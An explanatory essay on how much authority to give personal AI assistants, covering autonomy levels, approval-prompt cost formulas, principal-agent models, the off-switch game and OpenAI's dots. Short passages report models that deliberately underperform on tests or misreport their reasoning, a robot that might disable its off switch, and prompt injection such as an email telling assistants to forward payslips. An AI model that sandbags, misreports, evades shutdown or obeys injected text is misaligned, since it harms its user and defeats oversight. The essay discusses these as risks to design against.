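# Bounded personal AI assistants and autonomous agents: how much authority to delegate

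## What separates a bounded assistant from an autonomous agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps toward a goal. Companies sell agents in two broad designs. A bounded assistant serves one user, acts within limits that the user can see and change, and hands consequential decisions back to them. An autonomous agent plans and acts for long stretches without asking, and people at most monitor it. Both designs can run on the same model. They differ much more in what developers and users allow the software to do by itself than in what it is able to do.

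### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can write a reply to an email but cannot send it on its own. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program, often called a harness, and gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as searching the web, reading a mailbox or running code. Each tool comes with a short description of what it does and which inputs it needs. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final answer. This loop might run for a few steps or for thousands.

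Personal work usually also requires memory and connected accounts. Memory consists of notes that the harness saves in one session and supplies to the model in a later one, so the agent can still use a preference the user mentioned months earlier. Connected accounts are services such as email, a calendar or a bank, where the user signs in once and the harness keeps a credential that lets the agent act in the user's name. None of this changes the model itself, but its outputs now have effects, which is why *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes a model with tools and authority as part of a control loop and no longer just a producer of text.

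*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word "agent" has no settled meaning. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which is about language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so software that checks with its user at every step would hardly qualify. In a user study the paper cites, some participants were also unsure how far an agent would go, so they hesitated to give it any instruction. It seems cleaner to leave independence out of the definition and treat it as something that varies.

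### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do. Authority is what it is allowed to do, through its access, its rules and any standing permissions, which allow a kind of action without a new request each time. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement.

A system can be very capable and have very little authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supports oil-field engineers at ExxonMobil, where all six authors work. The engineers have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The system queries databases, interprets engineering drawings, analyses sensor data and runs physics calculations to size equipment. Its designers judge it capable of carrying out multi-step tasks under supervision, but they only let it advise, so an engineer can reject a bad recommendation before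 anyone acts on it. They limit it this way because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record of the truth, and a crew cannot undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

The same company runs a second system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. This one does act, with a person approving consequential repairs, because staff can verify and reverse the results. It still has less authority than it could use, since unsupervised repairs can corrupt downstream data. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could restrict it to giving advice without reassessing its capability. Their account is evidence that an organisation can set authority separately from capability, but it covers only two systems and gives no error figures, so it doesn't show whether ExxonMobil chose the right level of authority.

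An agent can also be highly autonomous while being able to do very little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool.

Authority and autonomy are easy to confuse. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who permits an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. Alice remains the accountable owner throughout. These terms set the agent's authority. Its autonomy depends on whether it places each trade silently or shows it to Alice first, and the $50,000 limit applies either way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an agent may have permission to take part in an action and still need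 a person's confirmation before the action goes ahead.

Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this is more than dividing up work, because assigning authority and responsibility also raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

Not everyone uses these words this way. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from end to end above a chosen success rate. This is a useful measure of capability, but it doesn't measure how closely people supervise the agent. A claim that agents are "becoming more autonomous" could therefore mean that they succeed at harder tasks or that people have stopped checking on them, and the two call for different responses.

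### Five levels, and an email about the rent

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left for the user. Their five levels are named after that role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels do not depend on the technology, they keep the model, tools, computer and request fixed and vary only the user's role.

The same exercise works for a household problem. Suppose a landlord emails a tenant to say that the rent will rise from $1,800 to $1,980 a month in March, and asks the tenant to confirm by Friday. The tenant's assistant can read the mailbox and the lease, search the web, send email, sign documents and change the monthly bank payment. It has these same abilities at every level.

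At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for particular jobs. The agent may make suggestions but does not act until the user invokes it or approves. So the tenant reads the email, decides to look at the lease first, and asks the assistant to find the clause on rent increases. Later the tenant asks for a list of nearby rents, then writes the reply, perhaps with help on the wording.

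At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the assistant both plan and do some of the work, so they need a shared view of progress and a way to pass control back and forth. For example, the assistant proposes to check the notice period, collect comparable rents and draft an answer. The tenant deletes one step and keeps the drafting. Halfway through, the tenant sees that the assistant is collecting rents from the wrong side of town and takes over the search.

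At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads the planning and does most of the work, but asks for knowledge and preferences that only the user has. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly, so the interface has to support more than a yes or a no. Here the assistant asks whether the tenant would rather move than pay $1,980, and whether they would sign for two years in return for a smaller increase. It then writes a reply based on the answers and revises it when the tenant objects to the tone.

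At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The agent must request approval before consequential actions, and the user must be able to set the conditions for asking. The tenant has told the assistant to check before it sends or signs anything. It does the research, settles on an offer of $1,890 with an eighteen-month lease, and presents a finished email for approval.

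The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than it looks, because the assistant now chooses what to propose. In Feng and colleagues' example of a research report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. The tenant at level 4 can still refuse the email, but nobody has asked whether the tenant would prefer to move, and a person looking at a reasonable draft may not think of it.

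At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The assistant negotiates, signs the new lease and raises the bank payment. The tenant can follow this in the log and shut the assistant down, but cannot tell it to ask for a new boiler as well. This definition is strict enough to exclude an agent that works all night but accepts a correction in the morning.

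Other writers are less strict about the top level. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five levels for public administration and let the observer intervene. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although Feng and colleagues had already placed two research systems at level 5. The scheme has still spread. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for instance, adopts it to rate the risk of agents that companies build for their own use.

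The main claim behind the levels is that developers can choose how autonomous an assistant is separately from how capable it is. The rent example gives this limited support, since one assistant with one set of tools fits all five descriptions. Some usage data also support it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's longest unattended coding sessions grew steadily and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that capability alone does not explain the growth.

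Capability does limit autonomy, though. Zheng and colleagues pair each level of capability with the highest level of autonomy an organisation may consider, because permission alone will not enable a forecasting tool to run a supply chain. Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate from autonomy, but the test they sketch for their own levels would depend heavily on how good the agent is at the task. An evaluator would run the agent without help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes a success threshold, and assign the level from the amount of help it needed.

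### Older scales and their critics

Engineers have graded automation like this for almost fifty years. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-step scale that became the standard reference. The scale runs from step 1, where the human makes and carries out every decision, to step 10, where the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

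Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The tenant might make the decision and leave all the reading, analysis and sending to the assistant. A single number for that arrangement would average the levels of stages that have little to do with each other.

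Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a more basic objection, that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions and argues that good design can often raise both, as with surgical robots that let a surgeon make more precise incisions. He also quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. His objection partly applies to the five levels. Each step up reduces the user's involvement, but a tenant whose assistant has collected thirty comparable rents in a minute probably has more control over the negotiation than one who had no time to look.

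### What a single scale leaves out

The most obvious omission is reach, for which Safin and Balta add a second five-step scale. An agent may work only on text it is given, use safe local tools, read outside sources, make changes that are easy to reverse (a draft, a pending record), or make changes that are hard to undo (a payment, a final submission). Two of their examples show why reach matters. One agent continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor checks only for exceptions. Another updates official records and sends formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. The legislation monitor ranks near the top of any autonomy scale and the record-updating tool near the bottom. Yet the tool's mistakes can do more harm, because a citizen may receive an incorrect official notice, whereas a mistake by the monitor only puts a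 poor summary on the dashboard.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that a financial system that can only recommend trades differs greatly from one that can execute them for millions of dollars. They profile agents on four dimensions: autonomy, causal impact, the complexity of the agent's goals and the range of its tasks. They also note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once a developer changes its tools or surroundings. So a buyer who knows which model a product uses still knows little about how much authority the product has.

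Reversibility depends partly on how far an action reaches. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one: a user can throw away a draft, but a sent message has already reached someone else. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it, though people tend to confuse it with approval. If the tenant clicks "approve" on an email that accepts the new rent, the acceptance is exactly as hard to withdraw as if the assistant had sent it unasked. Approval lets a person stop a mistake beforehand, whereas reversibility helps only afterwards, if somebody notices the mistake.

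Systems also differ in who starts the work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes between starting a task, breaking it into parts and carrying it out, and also covers who may change the terms of the collaboration. An assistant that notices the landlord's email, reads the lease and drafts three possible replies has started work unasked, but it has not committed the tenant to anything. How long an agent runs is a separate question, and a longer task is not necessarily riskier. A week of background reading can be less risky than one second of access to a bank account. Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks that last from an instant to weeks, with monitoring that may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events.

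Agents also differ in whom they answer to. The tenant's assistant is supposed to serve the tenant. If the landlord is a property company, the email may come from an agent that works for the company, and that agent could be just as polite and autonomous while negotiating for a different rent. A person or an organisation has to bear the consequences of what each agent does, because the agent does not bear them the way an employee would. A human operator is careful partly because a mistake could harm their own future. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* observes that when an AI system fails, the response happens outside the process that chose the action.

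These differences explain why a product marketed as an AI "coworker" can be hard to classify. It is a bounded assistant if its user can see and change its limits and it checks with the user before it sends, signs, pays for or deletes anything. This holds even if it starts work on its own, runs for hours and handles dozens of files, as an autonomous agent might. It may also operate at different levels for different tasks. For a tenant, it might search the web as freely as a level 5 agent, ask for approval before emailing the landlord, and leave signing the lease to the tenant.

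Much then depends on which decisions count as consequential, a question Feng and colleagues list among the open problems of level 4. Payments and signatures are easy cases. A short message asking the landlord whether the March date is flexible is harder to classify. An assistant might well send it without checking, though a tenant who was quietly planning to leave in February could have wanted it held back.

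## When is it worth letting an AI system decide without asking?

An assistant that asks before it acts uses up some of its user's time, and asking only helps if the user notices when something is wrong. A short calculation puts the two together. Suppose an assistant is about to do something that its user would not want with probability p, and that an unwanted action costs the user L. An approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action before it happens, costs c in time and interruption. A user who sees the prompt stops an unwanted action with probability r. On average the prompt saves p × r × L, so asking pays when

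p × r × L > c

Suppose an assistant that reorders household supplies gets one order in fifty wrong (p = 0.02). A wrong order costs $50, and answering an approval prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. Asking before each order is worthwhile only if the user catches more than half of the mistakes. A careful user who catches 90% of them saves an average of $0.90 per prompt, which is more than the prompt costs. A user who catches only 30% saves $0.30 and would be better off letting the same assistant order without asking.

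Suppose the assistant can also send irreversible bank transfers, and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, losing $20,000. The careful user now saves $1.80 per prompt and the careless one saves $0.60, so both should want the assistant to ask, even though a transfer is 200 times less likely to go wrong than an order.

The case for the transfer prompt is weaker than it looks because it depends on a rate that is very hard to measure. If the true rate is one in 100,000, even the careful user saves only $0.18, and under this formula the prompt isn't worth keeping. Telling the two rates apart would take data from tens of thousands of transfers. But averaging gives one $20,000 loss the same weight as four hundred $50 losses, and the single loss is worse for a household with $20,000 in savings. Such a household has good reason to keep the prompt even if the average is slightly against it.

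Being able to undo an action lowers L, the average loss from a wrong action. Say the assistant moves deleted files to a recycle bin. The user notices 80% of the wrong deletions and restores those files with $2 worth of effort, while the rest cost $50 each, as before. The average loss from a wrong deletion is then $11.60. If 2% of deletions are wrong (p = 0.02), each prompt saves even the careful user only about $0.21, so it makes more sense to keep the recycle bin and let the assistant delete files without asking.

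### Doing nothing, asking and acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding whether an assistant should act, ask the user, or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on for the Outlook mail program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

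The rule assigns a value to each combination of what the system does and what the user wanted. If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected value of acting is

g × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − g) × (value of acting when unwanted)

The expected values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest expected value. As g rises from 0 to 1, the best option usually changes from doing nothing to asking to acting, so the system needs only two threshold probabilities to choose among them.

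Some invented numbers show where the thresholds come from. Suppose a missed appointment costs the user $2, an unwanted one costs $5 in confusion, and a question costs $0.50. If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, doing nothing costs 2g dollars on average and acting costs 5(1 − g). The system should do nothing while g is below 25%, ask between 25% and 90%, and act above 90%. If the user is busy and a question costs $1.50, asking is never the best choice, and the system should act once g passes about 71%. A user who hates interruptions therefore ends up with a more autonomous assistant, but only if an unwanted action still costs $5. Horvitz points out that it often costs more when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting again.

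LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds. Horvitz also found ways to make questions less disruptive. His team measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar. This time increased with message length up to a point, so they had LookOut delay its offer to match. When LookOut could not determine a date, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A present-day assistant could similarly save a draft when it is unsure whether to send a message.

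If users always answer correctly, Horvitz's upper threshold agrees with the first formula, and the assistant should act without asking when the chance that the action is unwanted is below c/L. It would have to be more than 99% sure to place the $50 order and more than 99.9975% sure to make the $20,000 transfer. Probably no agent can estimate its own reliability as precisely as the transfer requires. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong. Confidence thresholds therefore suit calendar entries much better than bank transfers, for which a fixed rule of always asking is safer.

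### The right to decide and the power to decide

Both calculations treat r as a fact about how attentive a user is. Economists who study organisations have a theory of where that attentiveness comes from. They call the person who hands over a decision the principal and the one who receives it the agent. Here we call the second person the delegate, to avoid confusion with AI agents.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's board can overrule its managers but often approves whatever they propose. In the model, a principal and a delegate each try to find out how good several possible projects are. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If she fails, it is rational for her to accept the delegate's proposal, because some projects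 are bad and choosing blindly would probably be worse. Her acceptance gives the delegate real authority.

The model can be used to calculate what the right to decide is worth. Suppose a user's best insurance policy is worth $100 to the user, and the policy that an assistant would pick is worth $80 on average. The assistant has compared the policies properly in 90% of cases and the user in 10%. The average result is $74.80 if the user keeps the right to decide and $73.00 if the assistant decides. The $1.80 difference is the chance that both have compared the policies (0.1 × 0.9) times the $20 difference in value between their choices. The right adds value only in those cases, because a user who hasn't compared the policies has no basis for overruling the assistant. The assistant's choice therefore stands in 81% of cases even when the user has the right to decide. If the user had compared the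 policies 80% of the time, the same right would be worth $14.40, before subtracting the effort of comparing them.

Timing affects this too. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it reaches their desks. A tenant who sees an email to the landlord only once it's finished is in a similar position. But when some options would do real harm and the delegate can prove which ones, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until they see the proof. For example, a user with no time to compare insurance policies can still insist on seeing the clause that covers flooding.

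Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that a delegate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects, so a principal may gain by promising not to interfere. This probably applies poorly to AI agents, whose effort does not depend on expecting to get their way. They also argue that a principal with too many decisions to make learns too little about each and ends up endorsing poor ones, which applies very well to AI agents. As a compromise, they describe contingent delegation, in which the delegate starts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost, which she does only when the loss from continuing is large enough to justify it. An activity log with an undo button works this way, as long as someone reads the log and the action can still be undone.

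### When the delegate knows more

How much judgement a user should hand over to an assistant depends on what the assistant knows and how far its aims differ from the user's. A standard way to study this is to measure the loss from an error by its square, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. In *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026), for example, the principal wants an action x to match an unknown quantity θ and loses (x − θ)². The delegate knows more about θ but prefers a somewhat different action.

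The simplest case has a delegate who knows θ exactly and always chooses θ + b, where b is its bias. Delegating then costs b² every time. A principal who decides alone and knows only the average of θ will choose that average, and on average loses the variance of θ, σ². So the principal should delegate when

b² < σ²

Suppose a user is booking a hotel. Without research, the user's guess at the right price is off by a standard deviation of $40. The assistant has accurate market information but spends $25 more than the user would like. The user should let it book, because its squared bias (25² = 625) is smaller than the variance of the user's guess (40² = 1,600). If it overspends by $50, its squared bias is 2,500 and the user does better by guessing. If the assistant also makes random errors, their variance is added to its squared bias. With a bias of $25 and a standard deviation of $30, the total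 is 625 + 900 = 1,525, which leaves almost no reason to delegate.

The bias may also change with the situation. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies delegates whose bias grows or shrinks with the quantity in question. An assistant that always spends 10% too much wastes $20 on a $200 hotel and $200 on a $2,000 holiday, and if the loss is measured as the square of the overspend, it is a hundred times larger for the holiday. A user who is happy with the assistant's hotel bookings therefore knows very little about whether to let it book the holiday. One answer is to limit the delegate's choices, an approach economists have studied since Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984, as Espitia recounts. A cap of $240 a night stops the assistant from booking at $255 when the right price is $230, but it also forces a bad booking in the week of a trade fair, when every decent room costs $300.

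A user could instead ask the assistant for advice and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better by delegating the decision to a better-informed delegate than by asking for its advice, unless their aims differ by a lot relative to the principal's uncertainty. An adviser with different aims has an incentive to slant its advice when it knows someone else will decide. The principal knows this and discounts the advice, so useful information is lost. Keeping a veto also typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, except when the conflict is extreme.

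This is an argument against approval prompts only if the delegate adjusts its reports to get the result it wants. A hotel-booking assistant that is a bit careless about money doesn't do that. Its advice is as good as its bookings would have been, so the user can correct for the $25 and lose only time. Dessein's result also depends on the principal knowing how biased the delegate is. A new user doesn't know, and could reasonably keep the veto for a while to find out.

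Aghion and Tirole's managers are biased by private benefits, such as perks and careers. For an AI agent, Tomašev and colleagues point to different sources of bias: objectives that developers specified incompletely and loopholes that a system exploits to score well. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* notes that the quickest available move may not serve the institution that assigned the task. For example, an operations agent could restart a service to clear an error and interrupt somebody else's work. Espitia adds that a delegate can also be too timid. Delegation is useful only if the delegate acts on what it knows, so there is little point in handing a decision to an assistant that always falls back on the default.

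### The off-switch game

The economic models assume some conflict of aims, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a case with none. A robot's only goal is to do what is good for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Only the human knows U.

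Without the human, the robot's best option is to act if U is positive on average and to switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average. If it waits, a rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

On average, deferring to a rational human is never worse than deciding alone. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Its average value is 8 − 6 = 2, so a robot deciding alone would act. A rational human would block the action in the bad cases, making them worth 0, and allow it in the good ones, which still contribute 8. Deferring therefore adds 8 − 2 = 6, even though the robot was right that the action was probably good.

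The value of deferring comes entirely from the human's judgement. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so deferring adds 0. If the human stops a share r of the bad actions and allows all the good ones, deferring adds 6r, which matches p × r × L with p = 0.2 and L = 30. The game has no penalty for asking, so c doesn't appear. If the human also blocks a share f of the good actions, the value falls to 6r − 8f. If the human decides by coin flip, the value is −1, and the robot would serve them better by acting without asking. The first formula left out these mistaken refusals, which can matter as much for a useful action as the bad actions the human allows.

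Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. The researchers also consider a robot that is uncertain about U, the value of its proposed action to the human. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, they show that the value of deferring is the variance of U times a measure of how strongly the human's approval responds to U, minus the absolute value of the average U times the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worth most when the robot is unsure and the human's answer depends on how good the action is.

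Their model of human error is rather optimistic, since it assumes people err mostly when little is at stake. Someone who clicks "approve" out of habit errs just as often on large decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. That choice depends on five statistics, so a designer doesn't need to know the whole pattern.

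Making an agent as unsure as possible, so that it always asks, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. That is discouraging for general-purpose assistants, which have many possible actions.

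The game also has a single round, and the robot can learn what the human wants only through the off switch. An assistant with access to years of email has many other sources, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### Harm the user doesn't see

All of these models describe one principal and one delegate. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, take a wider view of delegation that covers permissions, monitoring, liability and attacks. Their framework is conceptual and they report no experiments, so it is most useful for identifying what a simple calculation misses.

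The most serious omission is probably the loss to other people. L counts only the user's loss, and the user decides whether the prompts stay on. Suppose an assistant drafts party invitations and occasionally mentions a friend's illness to the whole guest list. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.9, a loss of $5 to the user makes a prompt worth $0.09, and the user sensibly turns it off. If the friend's loss is $500, the prompt is worth $9.09 to the two of them together, but the friend has no say in the setting. Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar problem in markets for agents, where those that skip costly checks can undercut the rest. They want rules to require checks for some tasks, such as payments and the handling of health data, whatever users and developers would choose.

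Attackers also undermine these numbers. A rate of one bad order in fifty describes ordinary shopping, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page (prompt injection) tries to bring p close to 1 on that page and to make the resulting request look routine, which lowers r. A long record of harmless actions is weak evidence about this risk. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider what the agent could do if someone misled it. They would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, they propose permissions that the agent receives only when it needs them and that expire with the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. For example, an agent that has no access to a bank account while it reads web pages cannot empty the account, even if a page deceives it.

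Errors can also affect many users at once. Suppose a million people have assistants that each run a 2% risk of a $50 mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 20,000 people lose $50 on any given occasion. If all the assistants run on one model and share one flaw, there is a 2% chance that all million people lose $50 at once, and otherwise nobody does. The average loss is the same, but shops and banks that can handle refunds and support calls for 20,000 people may be unable to do so for a million, so each person's loss could be larger. Tomašev and colleagues call this dependence on a few models a "cognitive monoculture". It also weakens automated review, since a checker built on the same model may miss the same errors.

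The agent may also misreport what it knows. In the off-switch game the human knows U, but in practice a user often knows only what the agent's summary contains. If the summary omits the problem, whether deliberately or by mistake, r drops towards zero in the cases where the prompt was supposed to help. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it had reached its answer.

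Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify, from soft information, which the principal has to take on trust. An assistant's claim that a lease requires two months' notice is soft until the assistant shows the clause next to it. Tomašev and colleagues turn this distinction into a rule that a task should be handed over only if someone can check the result, and should otherwise be split until the pieces are checkable. A tenant cannot easily check whether an assistant negotiated well, but can check the notice period and the rents of five similar flats. Some tasks cannot be split this way because success is a matter of taste, and those need the user's involvement throughout.

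### Spending attention where it counts

The first formula assumes that r stays the same however many prompts a user receives. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many prompts start approving them without really checking, which this literature calls alarm fatigue or approval fatigue. Each prompt therefore makes the next one less useful.

Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions a day. Ten are risky, each with an 11% chance of a $50 mistake, and the other ninety each have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. If the assistant asks about everything and the user catches only 30% of the mistakes, the prompts save $30 a day and cost $50. If it asks about only the risky ten and the user catches 90%, the prompts save $49.50 and cost $5. The fall from 90% to 30% is an assumption, and the real figure has to be measured by watching people approve actions. Still, the example shows why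 a single setting for whether to ask is a poor control. Tomašev and colleagues want routine actions to run without interruption and uncertain or unexpected ones to require more from the user, such as a reason for approving. That only works if the system can tell which ten actions are risky, and they give no method for setting the cut-off.

For some jobs, writing the instructions, granting access and checking the result take too much effort to be worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the elaborate procedure for short, predictable tasks with low stakes. They also propose that agents start with mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of transactions, then work with less supervision as their record improves. They acknowledge that an agent can build a spotless record by accepting only easy work. In the earlier holiday booking example, you couldn't tell from fifty good hotel bookings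 how much a 10% bias would cost on a large purchase.

Long chains of delegation make a person's approval even weaker. If a user's assistant hires another agent, which hires a third, the user cannot realistically inspect the third agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a company would presumably have to cover its liability. Otherwise, the user may become what Elish (2019), cited by Tomašev and colleagues, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who has little control over the outcome and mainly serves to take the blame. Aghion and Tirole would describe that person's authority as formal but not real.

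A user's ability to judge can also decline over the years. Someone who no longer books trips or reads contracts gets worse at spotting a bad booking or a bad clause, so r falls even if prompts are rare and the user is paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that the system would otherwise handle, purely to keep them in practice. Each of these tasks wastes the user's time when judged on its own, and users who can turn this feature off probably will.

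## How do today's personal assistants limit what they may do?

Consumer assistants now combine approval prompts with several other kinds of limit. Suppose the tenant from the rent example asks an assistant how much notice the landlord has to give. Training should lead the model to look up the notice period without answering the landlord's email, since the tenant didn't ask it to. The assistant can open the lease only if the tenant has connected the account that holds it. If it tries to send a message, the software may ask the tenant for approval, and a separate program may check the message before it goes out. Afterwards the tenant may be able to read a log, pause the assistant or undo what it did.

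OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents launched in September 2026, both use such limits. Each runs on a cloud computer and can work while its user does something else.

### What the model treats as part of the task

Training is the only limit that applies to situations nobody wrote a rule for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" before a model takes on long or complex work with real-world effects. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The user can state the scope, or the context can imply it. Every scope must also include a time or condition after which the model stops until someone authorises more work.

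If the tenant asks for a cheaper flat by the end of the month, searching listings is clearly in scope and paying a deposit clearly isn't. The model should check before giving the tenant's phone number and salary to six letting agents, because the tenant may not have considered that side effect. The deadline sets the end point here, but many requests have no deadline. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests having a dot watch for apartments that match a budget, and a user who asks for that may never say when to stop. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec came out eleven months before dots did, and its rule about end points suits a single long job better than an assistant that is always on.

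The Model Spec also gives no authority by default to instructions in web pages, attachments or tool outputs. If the landlord's email contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the tenant's last three payslips, the model should treat it as information about the email and carry on with what the tenant asked. This is the model's own defence against prompt injection, and it works only when the model recognises where each piece of text came from.

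Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude (2026), relies more on judgement and less on specific rules. It compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do and takes care with any access they have been given. It says that waiting for a person during long tasks can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as posing a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making a choice that is easy to reverse. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action, which is also when the formula for approval prompts favours asking.

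The constitution also says Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Including actions they would prohibit covers far more cases than any list could, but it requires Claude to guess what they would say.

### How a dot gets access

OpenAI presents dots as agents that take on continuing responsibilities. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across apps the user chooses to connect. The user gives it goals and defines what it can do on its own.

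In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes the first few days with a dot, which began with a virtual Linux computer and no access to anything else. The dot asked for permission when a task needed another tool, and Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* (2026) explains that a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. That context may include the tenant's worries about money, even before the dot has access to any of the tenant's accounts.

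Asking for permission when a task needs it gives the user a reason to judge the request by. "I need your mailbox to find the lease" is easier to evaluate than a list of twenty permissions on the first day. But users judge each request separately, even though the permissions add up. A tenant might sensibly grant access to a mailbox in October and to a file store in November without noticing that the dot can now attach any private document to an email. Access to an app is also usually much broader than the task requires, so the dot can read the whole mailbox even if the lease is in one message.

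Access to the user's own computer requires another step. Voorhees had to grant the dot permission on the Mac itself and keep the ChatGPT app open there, and the dot could connect to only one Mac at a time. To let it update a script on a second machine, Voorhees had to connect to that machine remotely, authorise the dot there and then switch back. This was a nuisance, particularly on bad Wi-Fi, but it also protects the user, because an attacker who misleads the dot can't gain access to another Mac just by getting the dot to request it.

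Dots were also limited to one per user at launch. Voorhees would have liked several, which the rival Grok Bot allows, and had the impression that OpenAI was mainly trying to conserve server capacity. A single dot holds every permission the user grants, whereas multiple agents could make access easier to limit. For example, one agent could read web pages without access to the user's accounts, while another handled banking and never opened a web page. This advantage would disappear if the agents could freely pass each other instructions.

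### Rules, checks and unrequested work

Users can set their preferences for a dot's actions through a feature called Custom Rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts. The rules record what each user wants, which a general safety check can't account for. Because of the separate check, whether an action goes ahead doesn't depend only on the model that proposed it.

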